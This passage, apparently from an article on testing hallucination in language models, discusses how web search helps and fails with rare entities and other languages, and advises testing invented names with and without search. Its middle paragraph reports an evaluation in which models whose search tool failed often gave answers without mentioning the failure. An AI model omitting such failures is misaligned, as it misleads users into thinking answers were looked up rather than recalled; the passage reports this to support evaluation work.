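Search is less reliable for rare real entities. It may return pages that mention the name but not the requested fact, or pages about someone else with the same name, and the model can still guess. Jung and Gonen also warn that search may work less well in languages other than English, where a real entity may have few matching pages and the model may abstain unnecessarily. An empty result for a shopkeeper with no website is a good reason to abstain, but it isn't evidence that the shopkeeper doesn't exist.

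Some users can't search. Hospitals and security agencies may forbid it for privacy or safety, and others may lack the resources. A search tool can also fail. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require search while the tool was unavailable, then counted how often the final message didn't mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If the message doesn't mention the failure, the user may think the model looked up an answer that it gave from memory.

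A tester should therefore run invented names both with and without search. The hallucination rate without search measures how the model handles gaps in its knowledge, and the rate with search is closer to what most users of a commercial chatbot experience.
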